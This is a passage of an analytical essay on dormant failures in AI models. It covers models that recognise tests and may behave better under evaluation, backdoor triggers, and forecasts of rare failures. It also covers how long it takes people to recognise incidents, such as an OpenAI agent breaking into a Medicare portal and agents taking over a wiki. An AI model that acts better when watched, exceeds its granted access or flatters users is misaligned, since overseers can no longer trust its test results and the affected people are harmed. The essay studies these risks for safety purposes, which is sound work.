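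The rise from 19% to 27.2% is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the baseline, which is less than the increase of up to 50% described in the announcement. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 for the baseline if it also rests on 250. With about 120 versions to compare, a couple would show an increase that large by chance. The stronger evidence is that several politically sensitive terms all had the effect, but CrowdStrike gives no combined rate for them. The researchers checked the scoring model against one person's ratings of 85 answers and found it 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code. That single figure doesn't rule out that the scoring model judged code more harshly when the code mentioned Tibet.

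Outside coverage adds little. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an incident database entry, describes an earlier test by CrowdStrike itself. Uren's *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (2025), published in a newsletter, reports the November results. Neither repeats the experiment, but another laboratory could do so without DeepSeek's help because the weights are public and CrowdStrike published most of the wording it added to the prompts.

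If the finding holds up, this failure is less clear-cut than a backdoor. The cue makes a common fault somewhat more common, and most of the model's code is still sound even then. That limits the damage but makes the failure harder to recognize. A programmer in Lhasa who receives a flawed file can't tell whether the word "Tibet" contributed, because about one file in five is flawed without it. People could notice the pattern only by comparing hundreds of answers. DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, which users would notice much sooner.

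### Recognising a test

A tester who thought of it could ask about fishing trips or mention Tibet. But if a model behaves well only when a prompt looks like a test, trying more prompts that look like tests will never expose the fault. A deceptively aligned model would behave this way deliberately, but the same pattern could also arise without any plan. Developers correct a model's behaviour on prompts they have written or collected, and those prompts tend to share a style. MacDiarmid and colleagues' result shows that a correction can hold for prompts in that style and largely fail elsewhere. If a model can tell tests from real use, the correction may apply only to tests.

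Recent models can distinguish tests from real use fairly well when asked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, had 12 models read 746 records of conversations and agent work and classify each as a test or real use. Their AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. Among the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound, because a model in the middle of a task may never consider the question. They didn't measure whether the models would act on the answer.

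Researchers have also found that models distinguish tests from ordinary conversations internally, without being asked to. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built probes for six openly available models. At the best layer, each probe separated test prompts from ordinary conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. In the two models for which they could examine versions from successive stages of training, the distinction was present after pre-training and became clearer after fine-tuning on selected examples. As far as anyone knows, nobody deliberately trained the models to make this distinction.

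However, at least 93.9% of each model's answers to a set of honesty tests contained no sign that it suspected a test, and the probe was little better than a random direction at predicting which answers did contain one. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports that frontier models very rarely mention being tested, and adds that they are probably sometimes aware of it without saying so. Reading a model's reasoning is therefore a poor way to tell whether a test result can be trusted.

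Some of this apparent recognition may just be sensitivity to format. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that 24 of 37 open models could tell tests from real use better than chance, with a best score of 0.714. When the format no longer showed whether a prompt came from a benchmark, the best score fell to 0.622, and one Llama model's score fell from 0.644 to 0.491. Even so, if a model behaves better on anything laid out like a benchmark, its test results are misleading whether or not it understands what a benchmark is.

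Researchers disagree about whether the problem will grow with model size. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues measured the internal signal in 15 models and found that its change with size followed a regular mathematical law. Nayan and colleagues found that size had only a weak effect and post-training had a larger one. They measured the models' answers rather than their internals, which may explain part of the difference.

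### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test is harmless if the model would behave the same way regardless. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests and varied how they described the situation. Telling a model that the situation was real reduced average compliance by 5.8 percentage points, and telling it that a grader would assess the answer reduced it by 4.8. A model that behaved well only for examiners should have complied more when it believed the situation was real. Describing the situation as hypothetical raised compliance in a few models, by 30 points in one small Qwen model. They seem to have responded more to whether an answer would have consequences than to whether someone was checking it.

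Researchers can test the question more directly with steering. They find the internal signals that accompany a model's suspicion of a test, suppress them while the model works, and see whether it behaves worse. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, describes Anthropic's results for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic suppressed a signal associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned being tested much less often and misbehaved more. We would expect this if the model's good behaviour depended partly on suspecting a test.

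Later results are weaker. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing these signals in that model led to modest increases in misuse and in cooperation with harmful system prompts, with limited effects on Anthropic's other tests. Anthropic suggests that the model may be less safe in real use than in tests, or that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how it spots misuse. In the second case, it would be just as suspicious of a real criminal. Steering experiments can't easily distinguish these explanations because steering removes the suspicion either way. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models.

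Evaluators take the possibility seriously enough to withhold results. Anthropic decided not to report in full how Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved in scenarios that tempted it to commit blackmail or attempt murder. The company explained, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that the model often remarked that it was being tested and probably recognised the test in the other cases without saying so. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment for a similar reason. In June 2026 Anthropic said that its Mythos 5 model recognised tests at a significant rate, and that this was not always visible in its text. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that two recent Claude models refused to help with safety research much less often than earlier ones, but could not rule out that the models behaved differently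 because they recognised the test.

These decisions show that evaluators can't fully trust their own tests, but not that any released model behaves badly once the tests stop. If a model misbehaved whenever it judged that nobody was testing it, users would see the misbehaviour on the first day after release, because almost all use is real use. To stay dormant, the failure would need a further condition, such as access to a company's bank account. If testers simulated that condition and the model recognised the test, they would still miss the failure, so good behaviour with a fake bank account would be very weak evidence of how the model would behave with a real one.

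### How to count unplanted failures

Nobody has measured how often released models carry unplanted dormant failures. A developer could start with a model it already sells and sort the training data by subject, format and source. For each group, testers would write pairs of prompts like those about fish, one with the group's distinctive features and one without, and compare how often the model misbehaves. Murray and colleagues' tool, SURF, which uses the structure of post-training data to look for unintended behaviours, could suggest where to begin. The prompts should include work with real software tools as well as conversation, because MacDiarmid and colleagues found misalignment in such work that safety training had missed. An outside body should choose the groups so that the developer can't avoid the ones it has doubts about.

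To estimate how many failures such a search misses, the developer could train 20 copies of the model, each with a small batch of bad data diluted as it might be after a real mistake, and mix these copies in with the unaltered model without telling the testers. If the testers caught 16 of the 20 and also found four failures in the unaltered model, they would have missed about a fifth of its failures too, so it would have about five in the groups they tested. This assumes that accidental failures are as easy to find as the ones the developer arranged, which is doubtful for triggers as strange as some of those that followed inoculation prompting.

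The number of groups also matters. If testers tried 300 randomly chosen groups and found no failure, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of groups had a failure their method could detect. But if the data contained 10,000 groups, about 100 could still have dormant failures. A firm would want testers to focus on the groups closest to the work it plans to hand over. CrowdStrike similarly advises companies to test a coding assistant in the setting where they will use it rather than rely on generic benchmarks.

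To check whether a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its developer could audit a sample of its real conversations and agent work, and compare the rate of misbehaviour there with the rate in tests of the same kinds of task. Developers could also make tests harder to recognise. UK AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic deployment, and *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that recognition depends on how plausible the task is, so more believable tasks should help. If the two rates matched for several models, including on tasks where misbehaviour would have brought an advantage, there would be much less reason to think that test recognition hides misbehaviour. If misbehaviour was consistently more common in real use, developers could publish the difference alongside their test results, and firms could allow for it when deciding how much authority to give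 a model.

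## How quickly does wide use reveal rare failures?

A popular assistant answers far more prompts in a day than its testers tried before release, so defenders of resilience expect wide use to reveal rare failures quickly. They are right that a failure will soon occur for the first time if its trigger turns up at random. But developers can audit only a sample of real conversations, and the failure can occur in any of them, so recognizing it can take much longer. More people suffer the failure in the meantime.

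### From a clean test to a first activation

Let *p* be the probability that any one query sets off a particular failure, and let *N* be the number of queries. One query avoids the failure with probability 1 − *p*. If the queries are independent, all of them avoid it with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one activation is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If one query in 10 million triggers a failure, a test of 100,000 queries has about a 1% chance of producing it. On a day with 100 million queries, the chance is above 99.99%, and users will encounter the failure about ten times on average.

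Before release, developers don't know *p*, only that *n* tests came back clean. They can calculate a 95% upper confidence limit on *p* by solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives the value at which *n* clean tests would have had only a 5% chance. The solution is very close to 3/*n*, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three. After 100,000 clean tests, *p* could still be as high as 0.00003, or about one in 33,000. At 100 million queries a day, that would mean 3,000 activations a day.

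The true number may well be zero. But a developer would need 300 million clean tests to lower the limit to one activation a day by the same rule, as many as there are real uses in three days.

### Forecasting from near misses

The rule of three treats every clean answer alike, although some prompts come much closer to failing than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use that difference to get more out of the same tests. A prompt that gets a refusal today may get a harmful answer on the five-hundredth attempt. They call the chance that a given prompt produces the behaviour its elicitation probability. Their method has three steps:

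1. Measure the elicitation probability of each prompt in a test set of, say, 1,000.
2. Take the ten highest and convert them to a scale on which, if the statistical theory of extreme values applies, the logarithm of their rarity falls on a straight line.
3. Extend the line to estimate how high the worst prompt will score among 10,000 or 90,000 prompts.

They also use the forecast scores to compute the chance that at least one of many queries goes wrong, by multiplying the queries' chances of going right and subtracting the result from 1. If every query had the same elicitation probability, this would be the formula above.

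In the main experiments, a model wrote 100,000 prompts asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. The forecasts used as few as 100 of these prompts to predict risk in sets up to about a thousand times larger. When forecasting the worst of 90,000 prompts from 900, 86% of forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true risk. Over a wider range of settings, 72% of forecasts of the worst prompt were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of thousands on average.

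A simpler method that Jones and colleagues used for comparison did worse, missing by 2.4 orders of magnitude on average. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their own method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they reassure the developer. Jones and colleagues had smaller errors when they forecast how often a model would choose to seek power or avoid being shut down, but they tested this with multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently when doing real work.

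A forecast that is wrong by a factor of ten would still be useful. A developer might expect the first activation on the tenth day and see it on the first, but that is much better than expecting none. A bigger limitation is the method's main assumption, that the test prompts come from the same population as the prompts users will send. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the two differ, though they point out that attackers adapt to a model and that users put it to new purposes. A trial with a small group of users can make the test prompts more realistic, but it can't anticipate later changes.

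Narrow triggers cause a second problem, because the method extrapolates from prompts that come close to failing. A model with the "Quartz ledger" backdoor answers almost normally until the phrase appears, so the ten highest scores in a test without the phrase would show little or no sign of it. In the database example, the method might work if similar file formats sometimes caused the same mistake. The method is poorly suited to backdoors and better suited to failures that become gradually more likely as prompts become more unusual.

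Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could also run the method after release. A monitor would track the highest elicitation probability so far and estimate how much longer the system could run at low risk. This could warn a developer before the first activation, whereas users can report a failure only after it happens.

Developers who can predict how often a failure will occur still need examples of it to work out which situations trigger it and how bad it gets. For a behaviour with probability *p*, ordinary sampling takes about 1/*p* attempts to find each example. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether other methods can find examples with fewer attempts. The researchers generated a billion answers from a small Qwen model, 50 million to each of 20 prompts, and used text searches to pick out seven stand-ins for unwanted behaviour, such as swearing or slipping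 into Chinese. Their 21 test cases have probabilities from about one in ten to one in 100,000. When the prompt asked whether it is healthy to feel empathy for suffering video game characters, the model swore in about one answer in 56,000. A tester who collected 100,000 answers to that question would have about a 17% chance of seeing no swearing.

Xun and colleagues then compared ways of making the model produce the rare behaviour more often without changing what it looks like. Telling the model to swear takes little compute, but the results differ a lot from what the model does unprompted. Training it on genuine examples gave closer results, but matched the low-compute methods only after about a million runs, most of which were needed to find the examples. They found no method that was both efficient and faithful to the unprompted behaviour.

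They also tested two more serious behaviours, including encouraging a user to commit suicide. These occurred in 2 to 9 of every 10,000 answers, which is not especially rare, but every method did worse on them. Even an explicit instruction to encourage suicide never produced the behaviour in as many as a tenth of answers, the minimum for a method to count as successful.

Xun and colleagues gave each method a fixed prompt and a named behaviour. Someone looking for a dormant failure usually has neither, so their task is harder than the one these methods failed. For now, users will keep finding many rare failures before developers do.

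### Recognition takes longer than activation

The first activation doesn't help anyone unless somebody recognises it. Suppose that people recognise each activation with probability *d*. On average, 1/*d* activations then occur up to and including the one that someone recognises. If the developer needs *R* days to repair the failure, more will occur in the meantime. With *N* now standing for queries a day, the expected total is:

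1/*d* + *pNR*

This is simple arithmetic, not a published result. It assumes that activations are independent, that people are equally likely to recognise each one, and that the volume of use stays constant. In the story of the coding assistant, the old file format turned up twice a day and the archivist spotted the fault after about sixteen activations, as we would expect if *d* were about one in sixteen.

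For a consumer assistant, *d* is probably much lower. Most users who get a bad answer will ignore it, try again or blame themselves. The few who complain will mostly describe symptoms that the company hears about every day for other reasons. Suppose people recognise one activation in 1,000, repair takes three days, and one query in 10 million triggers the failure.

| Queries a day | Chance of recognising each activation | Expected days until recognition | Expected activations before repair |
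|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 1,030 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1,300 |
| 100 million | 1 in 100 | 10 | 130 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 | 1 | 400 |

With ten times as many queries, people recognise the failure in a tenth of the time, but slightly more of them suffer it. The expected number of activations before recognition is 1/*d*, where *d* is the chance that a given activation is recognised, and it doesn't depend on how many people use the system or how rare the trigger is. With more queries, those activations happen sooner, and more follow while the developer works on the repair. Making recognition ten times as likely shortens the delay just as much, and it cuts the total number of activations from 1,030 to 130.

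Higher volume does help staged trust, because it reveals failures in fewer days. A failure that takes ten days to find will probably come to light before a firm promotes its payments assistant, but one that takes 100 days may not. For the people harmed by the early activations, the number of activations before the failure is found matters more than the number of days.

Recognition can also take much longer than the average. In the first row of the table, there is a 5% chance that it takes more than 3,000 activations, or about 300 days. Uncertainty about *d* raises the expected number of activations. If the developer thinks *d* is equally likely to be one in 100 or one in 10,000, the expected number before recognition is about 5,000, the average of about 100 in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

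The independence assumption can fail in either direction. Users compare notes on forums, so the fiftieth complaint about a fault may get attention that the first did not, and people then recognize the fault sooner than the formula predicts. But if a fault only makes a common problem somewhat more common, as CrowdStrike reported for DeepSeek-R1's code, nobody can identify any individual activation.

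A clean record is also weaker evidence when people recognise few of the failures. If people recognise a fraction *d* of activations, and *n* queries pass without anyone recognising a failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit for *p* of 3/(*dn*) rather than 3/*n*. A month at 100 million queries a day is 3 billion queries. If *d* is one in 1,000, *p* could still be as high as one in a million after a clean month, which would mean 100 activations a day. That limit is only about 30 times lower than the one from 100,000 clean tests in which someone checked every answer, even though the month had 30,000 times as many queries.

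Developers could estimate *d* for each type of fault. After they repair a fault, they can search their logs for the requests it affected and divide the number of reports that identified it by the number of affected requests. They could then work out how strongly a month without reports suggests that such faults are rare or absent.

### Triggers that volume does not reach

This reasoning applies to triggers that occur by chance. If someone checked every answer for a year at 100 million queries a day and found no failures, the limit for such a trigger would be below one in 10 billion. That result would not change the probability of a failure triggered by next year's date, because the trigger could not have occurred during the year checked, as with the payments firm's record.

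The formulas don't fit a trigger chosen by an attacker either, because it has no steady probability. The attacker can also lower *d* by choosing victims who keep poor records or by using a secret phrase only once.

Even triggers that arise by chance may take a long time to appear if they occur only in consequential work. Suppose a model advises emergency dispatchers on 500 calls a day, and one call in 100,000 triggers a failure. On average, the first failure would appear after about 200 days. In a consumer chatbot with 100 million queries a day, a failure with the same probability would occur 1,000 times a day. Use is heaviest where mistakes do little harm, as intended under staged trust, but chat will not reveal a trigger that occurs only in dispatching.

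The payments firm can shorten the wait by relying on other firms' records. If 10,000 firms use the same model to pay suppliers, two months of their combined use equals about 1,700 years at one firm. An unusual invoice that appears once in 200 years at any one firm would have turned up about eight times. This is a strong argument for wide use, and it partly answers the objection that a firm's record may be clean only because the trigger has never come up there. It depends on the firms using the same version of the model in similar ways, and on their telling the developer, or one another, when a payment goes wrong.

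### The record of ordinary software

Adams (1984), in *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products*, analysed failures in nine IBM software products and estimated how long one customer's machine would have to run, on average, before each fault caused a failure. For about a third of the faults, the estimate was roughly 5,000 years. Only about 2% would cause a failure on one machine at least once every five years, on average, and these caused most of the failures.

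Nobody could find a 5,000-year fault by running one machine, but with 5,000 machines in use, each such fault will appear about once a year. This supports the claim that wide use exposes what testing misses. However, a program can have many of these faults. If it has 1,000, each machine will encounter one about every five years, and repairing any single fault will make almost no difference. Adams concluded that customers should not rush to install fixes for faults they had not encountered, partly because a fix can introduce new ones. Dormant failures in AI systems might be similar. A thousand failures that each occur once in 10 billion queries are together as common as the single failure in the table, but the developer would have to recognise and repair them one at a time.

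Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined how much a failure-free record can prove about software that lives depend on. In their analysis, a program that has run for some number of hours without failing, with no other evidence about it, has only about an even chance of running as long again without failing. For the most critical functions of a civil aircraft, the target is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours. By the rule of three, showing that by testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years on one machine. They concluded that testing could not support such claims, and that other evidence, such as the quality of the design process or the record of similar products, was also far from enough.

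Under the even-odds rule, a year of AI-assisted payments without a failure supports roughly even odds of another failure-free year of the same payments. That is weak support for letting the assistant handle ten times as much money. The rule also assumes that the program will keep receiving the same sorts of inputs.

### How long recognition has taken

The companies involved in several recent failures have published fairly detailed accounts of them. We can use these accounts to compare when a fault first affected someone with when people realized it existed.

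The fastest recognition came after the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the new tone affected ordinary conversation, so many people encountered it at once.

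The update was already flattering users before its release. The small group of users who tried it in advance liked it, and it did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of these measured flattery. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because the other results were positive. The failure was common in that trial, but OpenAI did not recognize it because it was measuring users' approval, and the flattery pleased them.

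Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers faults in the systems that run the Claude models, not in the models' weights. From 5 August 2025, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong kind of server. Users began reporting problems early that month, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual complaints until late August, when it opened an investigation. A routine change on 29 August made the error more frequent, and at the worst hour it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of the people who used Anthropic's coding tool in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Engineers deployed a fix on 4 September, and it reached the last platform two weeks later.

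If a large service misroutes one request in 125, the fault first occurs within seconds. All of the delay was in recognizing it. Anthropic's tests missed the drop in quality because Claude often recovered from a single mistake, and privacy controls limited engineers' access to users' conversations. Two more faults appeared on 25 and 26 August with different symptoms, including stray Thai and Chinese characters in English answers, which made the reports confusing and contradictory. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on the live service.

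One of those two later faults was truly dormant. A flaw in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip, sometimes made the system discard the most likely next word, but only with certain settings. In December 2024, Anthropic had introduced a workaround for a different problem that happened to mask this one. In August, engineers believed they had found the root cause of that earlier problem, so they removed the workaround and exposed the flaw. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The results even changed depending on whether debugging tools were switched on, though the flaw was not deliberately concealed. Repairing one fault had triggered another, as Adams's caution about fixes would lead us to expect.

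On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Australia's Medicare health insurance programme, after failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after searching back through billions of training and evaluation runs. The company emailed the agency responsible on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the message the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September.

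OpenAI's review found no sign that the agent had read patient records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologizes for the access and for how it handled its response. Australia's own systems had also missed the intrusion, and the government will investigate why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). This activation took place inside OpenAI's own training and evaluation, where testers might be expected to notice it, but with billions of runs to look through, nobody had.

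The oldest failures in the comparison are security flaws in ordinary software. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos Preview model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw allowed an attacker to crash a machine remotely. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and was in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching it.

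| Failure | Began | Recognised | Delay | Truly dormant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | 24 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | 3 days | No. It affected ordinary conversation |
| Claude requests sent to wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | Late August to early September 2025 | 3 to 4 weeks | No. It affected users from the first day |
| Stray characters in Claude's answers | 25 August 2025 | By 2 September 2025 | About 8 days | No |
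| Compiler flaw affecting Claude | Masked since December 2024, exposed in late August 2025 | By 4 September 2025 | About 9 days after exposure, 9 months after masking | Yes |
| Access to Australian Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August 2026 | Up to 54 days | No. It occurred in OpenAI's own runs, but nobody noticed |
| OpenBSD flaw | About 1999 | 2026 | 27 years | Yes, with a chosen trigger |

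Most of the failures in the table were never dormant, so their delays measure how long people took to recognise them, not how long a trigger took to appear. Failures that were active from the first day still took between three days and nearly two months to recognise. The two dormant faults were in conventional code, and none of the six was a behaviour hidden in a model's weights until a rare prompt triggered it. The table may also make recognition look faster than it is, because it can't include failures that nobody has recognised yet.

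The compiler and OpenBSD rows differ enormously, mostly because of their triggers. Ordinary traffic set off the compiler flaw as soon as Anthropic removed the workaround. The OpenBSD flaw needed a deliberately malformed message, which honest users do not send, so decades of wide use did not reveal it, and finding it took a search of the code. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI will help defenders search their own systems, though a model's weights are much harder to search than source code.

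### How drug regulators find rare effects

Medicine has an established system for finding harms that testing missed. The final trials of a new drug typically involve between 300 and 3,000 patients. By the rule of three, even if none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, it could still affect up to one patient in 1,000. Regulators accept this and keep monitoring drugs after approval.

In the United States, a company that learns of a serious suspected reaction not listed on its drug's label has 15 days to report it to the Food and Drug Administration, even without proof that the drug caused it. Doctors and patients can also report reactions directly. Analysts then look for combinations of drug and symptom that are reported more often than chance would predict, and check the promising combinations against insurance and hospital records, where they can count everyone who took the drug.

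The case of RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus that American infants began receiving in late 1998, follows these steps closely. In trials with about 10,000 vaccinated infants, five developed a dangerous blockage of the bowel, too few to stand out from the cases that occur naturally. By the summer of 1999, doctors had given about 1.5 million doses and officials had 15 reports of the blockage. That was about the number expected by chance within a week of vaccination, but officials knew that doctors report only some of the cases they see, so the true number was probably larger. In July they recommended suspending the vaccine while they investigated, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. A later study compared affected infants with healthy ones and estimated that the vaccine had caused the blockage in between one in 5,000 and one in 10,000 vaccinated infants.

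Officials recognised that risk in under a year because they had a count of doses, a natural rate to compare with and a single place that collected reports. They also had the authority to act on suspicion. They succeeded despite a poor reporting rate. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. Even when the equivalent of *d* is around one in 17, a signal can build up quickly if all the reports reach people who are looking for patterns.

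Drug surveillance is much slower to detect harms that depend on a future condition. From the 1940s, doctors prescribed the hormone diethylstilbestrol to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 three doctors in Boston reported that, among eight young women with a very rare vaginal cancer, seven had mothers who had taken the drug while pregnant with them. The cancer appeared only when the daughters reached their teens or early twenties, so giving the drug to more mothers in its first decade would not have revealed the harm any sooner. The doctors recognised it only because the cancer was so unusual in women that young. A delayed failure that looked like a common illness might have escaped notice for much longer.

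### Reporting duties for AI

Two laws now require the largest AI developers to report some incidents. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents are those that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act's code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if someone's life is in imminent danger.

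These duties apply only after a harm becomes serious, whereas drug companies have to report suspicions. Under either law, the coding company in the earlier example probably would not have had to report its sixteen deleted files. California's definition mostly requires death or injury, so a break-in at a statistics portal that exposed no patient records would probably fall outside it. The definition does include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. That clause comes closest to covering a dormant failure with a chosen trigger, but it takes effect only once the developer has discovered the deception.

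Reports can show how common a failure is only if someone also knows how many queries the model has handled. A developer that runs its own model can count them. When a company publishes its model's weights, thousands of others run copies, and nobody knows the total number of queries, the equivalent of the number of doses of a medicine. A regulator that received 15 reports about such a model could not tell whether they came from a million queries or a trillion.

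Public databases cover some of the gap. The OECD runs a monitor that collects press reports and labels them as incidents or hazards. It includes whatever journalists write about, which can be quite minor. One entry, *OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Experience Temporary File Upload Outage* (2026), describes a fault that stopped people uploading files for about four hours and did no harm beyond inconvenience.

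The monitor cannot record failures that companies conceal. Fortune (2026) reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki site earlier in the year, in events much like those that preceded the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to say nothing. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured them. If the employees' account is accurate, the company had recognised the failure, but nobody outside had the warning they needed to look for the same behaviour on their own sites. US law requires drug companies to report serious and unexpected reactions within 15 days.

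## How much harm can a first activation do?

If people need a thousand activations to recognise a failure, but each one wastes ten minutes of a user's time, hardly anyone will remember the failure a year later. Defenders of resilience can therefore grant that dormant failures persist, arise by accident and go unrecognised for months, and still make a strong case that the first activation happens in one place, in a system with limited authority and other defences around it. Somebody loses some money or data, and people find the cause and warn the system's other users. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor add that consequential decisions already have layers of protection, from financial controls to safety regulations.

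The reply is right about many uses of AI. Whether it is right about a particular use depends on how much authority the system has, how many copies fail together, how fast the damage happens, and how much of it people can reverse.

### What sets the size of the first harm

A first activation could do less harm in a shop's support chatbot, which can answer questions and refund up to $50, than in an agent that opens and closes switches on a regional power network.

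| | Support chatbot | Agent running a power network |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Refunds of up to $50 | Electricity for three million homes |
| Copies affected | One conversation, if the trigger is one customer's odd question | One control centre, but the whole region depends on it |
| Speed | Staff have days to notice a bad refund | Overloaded lines can cut out within minutes |
| Reversibility | The shop can write off the money | Power returns in hours or days, but nobody can reverse deaths or quickly replace wrecked equipment |

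A dormant fault helped cause a blackout on an even larger scale in August 2003. The alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, stopped working without any visible sign, so the operators did not learn that their lines were failing. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, at an estimated cost of $4 billion to $10 billion. The software's maker, GE Energy, traced the fault to two processes that could interfere with each other if they ran at almost the same moment. A GE manager told the journalist Kevin Poulsen in 2004 that the software had run for more than three million hours without this happening. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a failure rate as high as one per million hours.

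Overgrown trees and badly trained operators contributed too, and without them the alarm fault might have been only a nuisance. The software could not open any switches, but because the operators relied on it, it had more influence over the network than its permissions would suggest. An AI system that only gives advice can gain similar influence once people stop checking the advice.

CrowdStrike, the security company that tested DeepSeek-R1's code, had a dormant fault in its own software that affected far more copies. One part of the program was built to read 21 pieces of information, but another part supplied only 20. No test or earlier update had used the twenty-first, so the mismatch had no effect for months. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers a routine update that did use it, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, including many in airlines, hospitals and banks. The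 company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but the crashed computers could not download a correction, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

That fault first activated in 8.5 million places at once. AI systems are open to the same problem because a developer that runs its own model can change it for every customer on the same day. A failure triggered by a date would also activate in every copy at the same time.

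### Low-stakes and high-stakes decisions

In his 2021 post *Low-stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, called a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. Only average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system, so they can keep training it on its latest work. If circumstances change and it starts to make bad decisions, they can see the results and correct it before those decisions do much harm. In a high-stakes setting, a few bad decisions can do unacceptable damage before anyone retrains the system, so it has to cope with situations it has never encountered.

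Christiano used the distinction to divide up research problems, but it also shows where the reply about first harms holds. The expected harm from a failure is the average harm per activation times the number of activations expected before repair. The consumer assistant, with 100 million queries a day and one in 1,000 activations recognised, was expected to have 1,030 activations before repair. If each activation is a mistaken refund of $50, the failure costs about $51,500, a small loss for a business of that size.

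If the model advised on drug doses and one activation in 100 killed a patient, the same 1,030 activations would cause about ten deaths. This work is not low-stakes, because people need so many answers to recognise the failure. Someone judging one answer at a time might miss this, since almost every answer would do no harm. Christiano's definition depends on developers finding out which decisions were bad.

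This calculation also leaves out failures that strike many copies at once, which may do all their damage before there is a second activation to learn from. A low-stakes setting can become a high-stakes one without anyone deciding it should. A hospital might use a model to draft letters, then let it suggest doses, and then stop checking the suggestions because they have been right for a year.

### When someone picks the moment

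If a trigger turns up by chance, the first harm is a random draw from all the harms the system could do, but an attacker who controls the trigger can wait until they can cause the largest one.

Suppose the payments firm's account holds $20,000 on most days but $2 million on its monthly payday. If a chance trigger empties the account on a random day, the expected loss in a 30-day month is about $86,000. An attacker would wait for payday and take $2 million, about 23 times as much. If 10,000 such firms use the same assistant and share a payday, the attacker could send them all an invoice containing the trigger phrase. The assistants would then try to transfer $20 billion, about 230,000 times the expected loss from a chance trigger at one firm. Banks would probably stop some of the payments, but an attacker can study the safeguards and look for a route around them, while a chance fault would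 avoid them only by luck.

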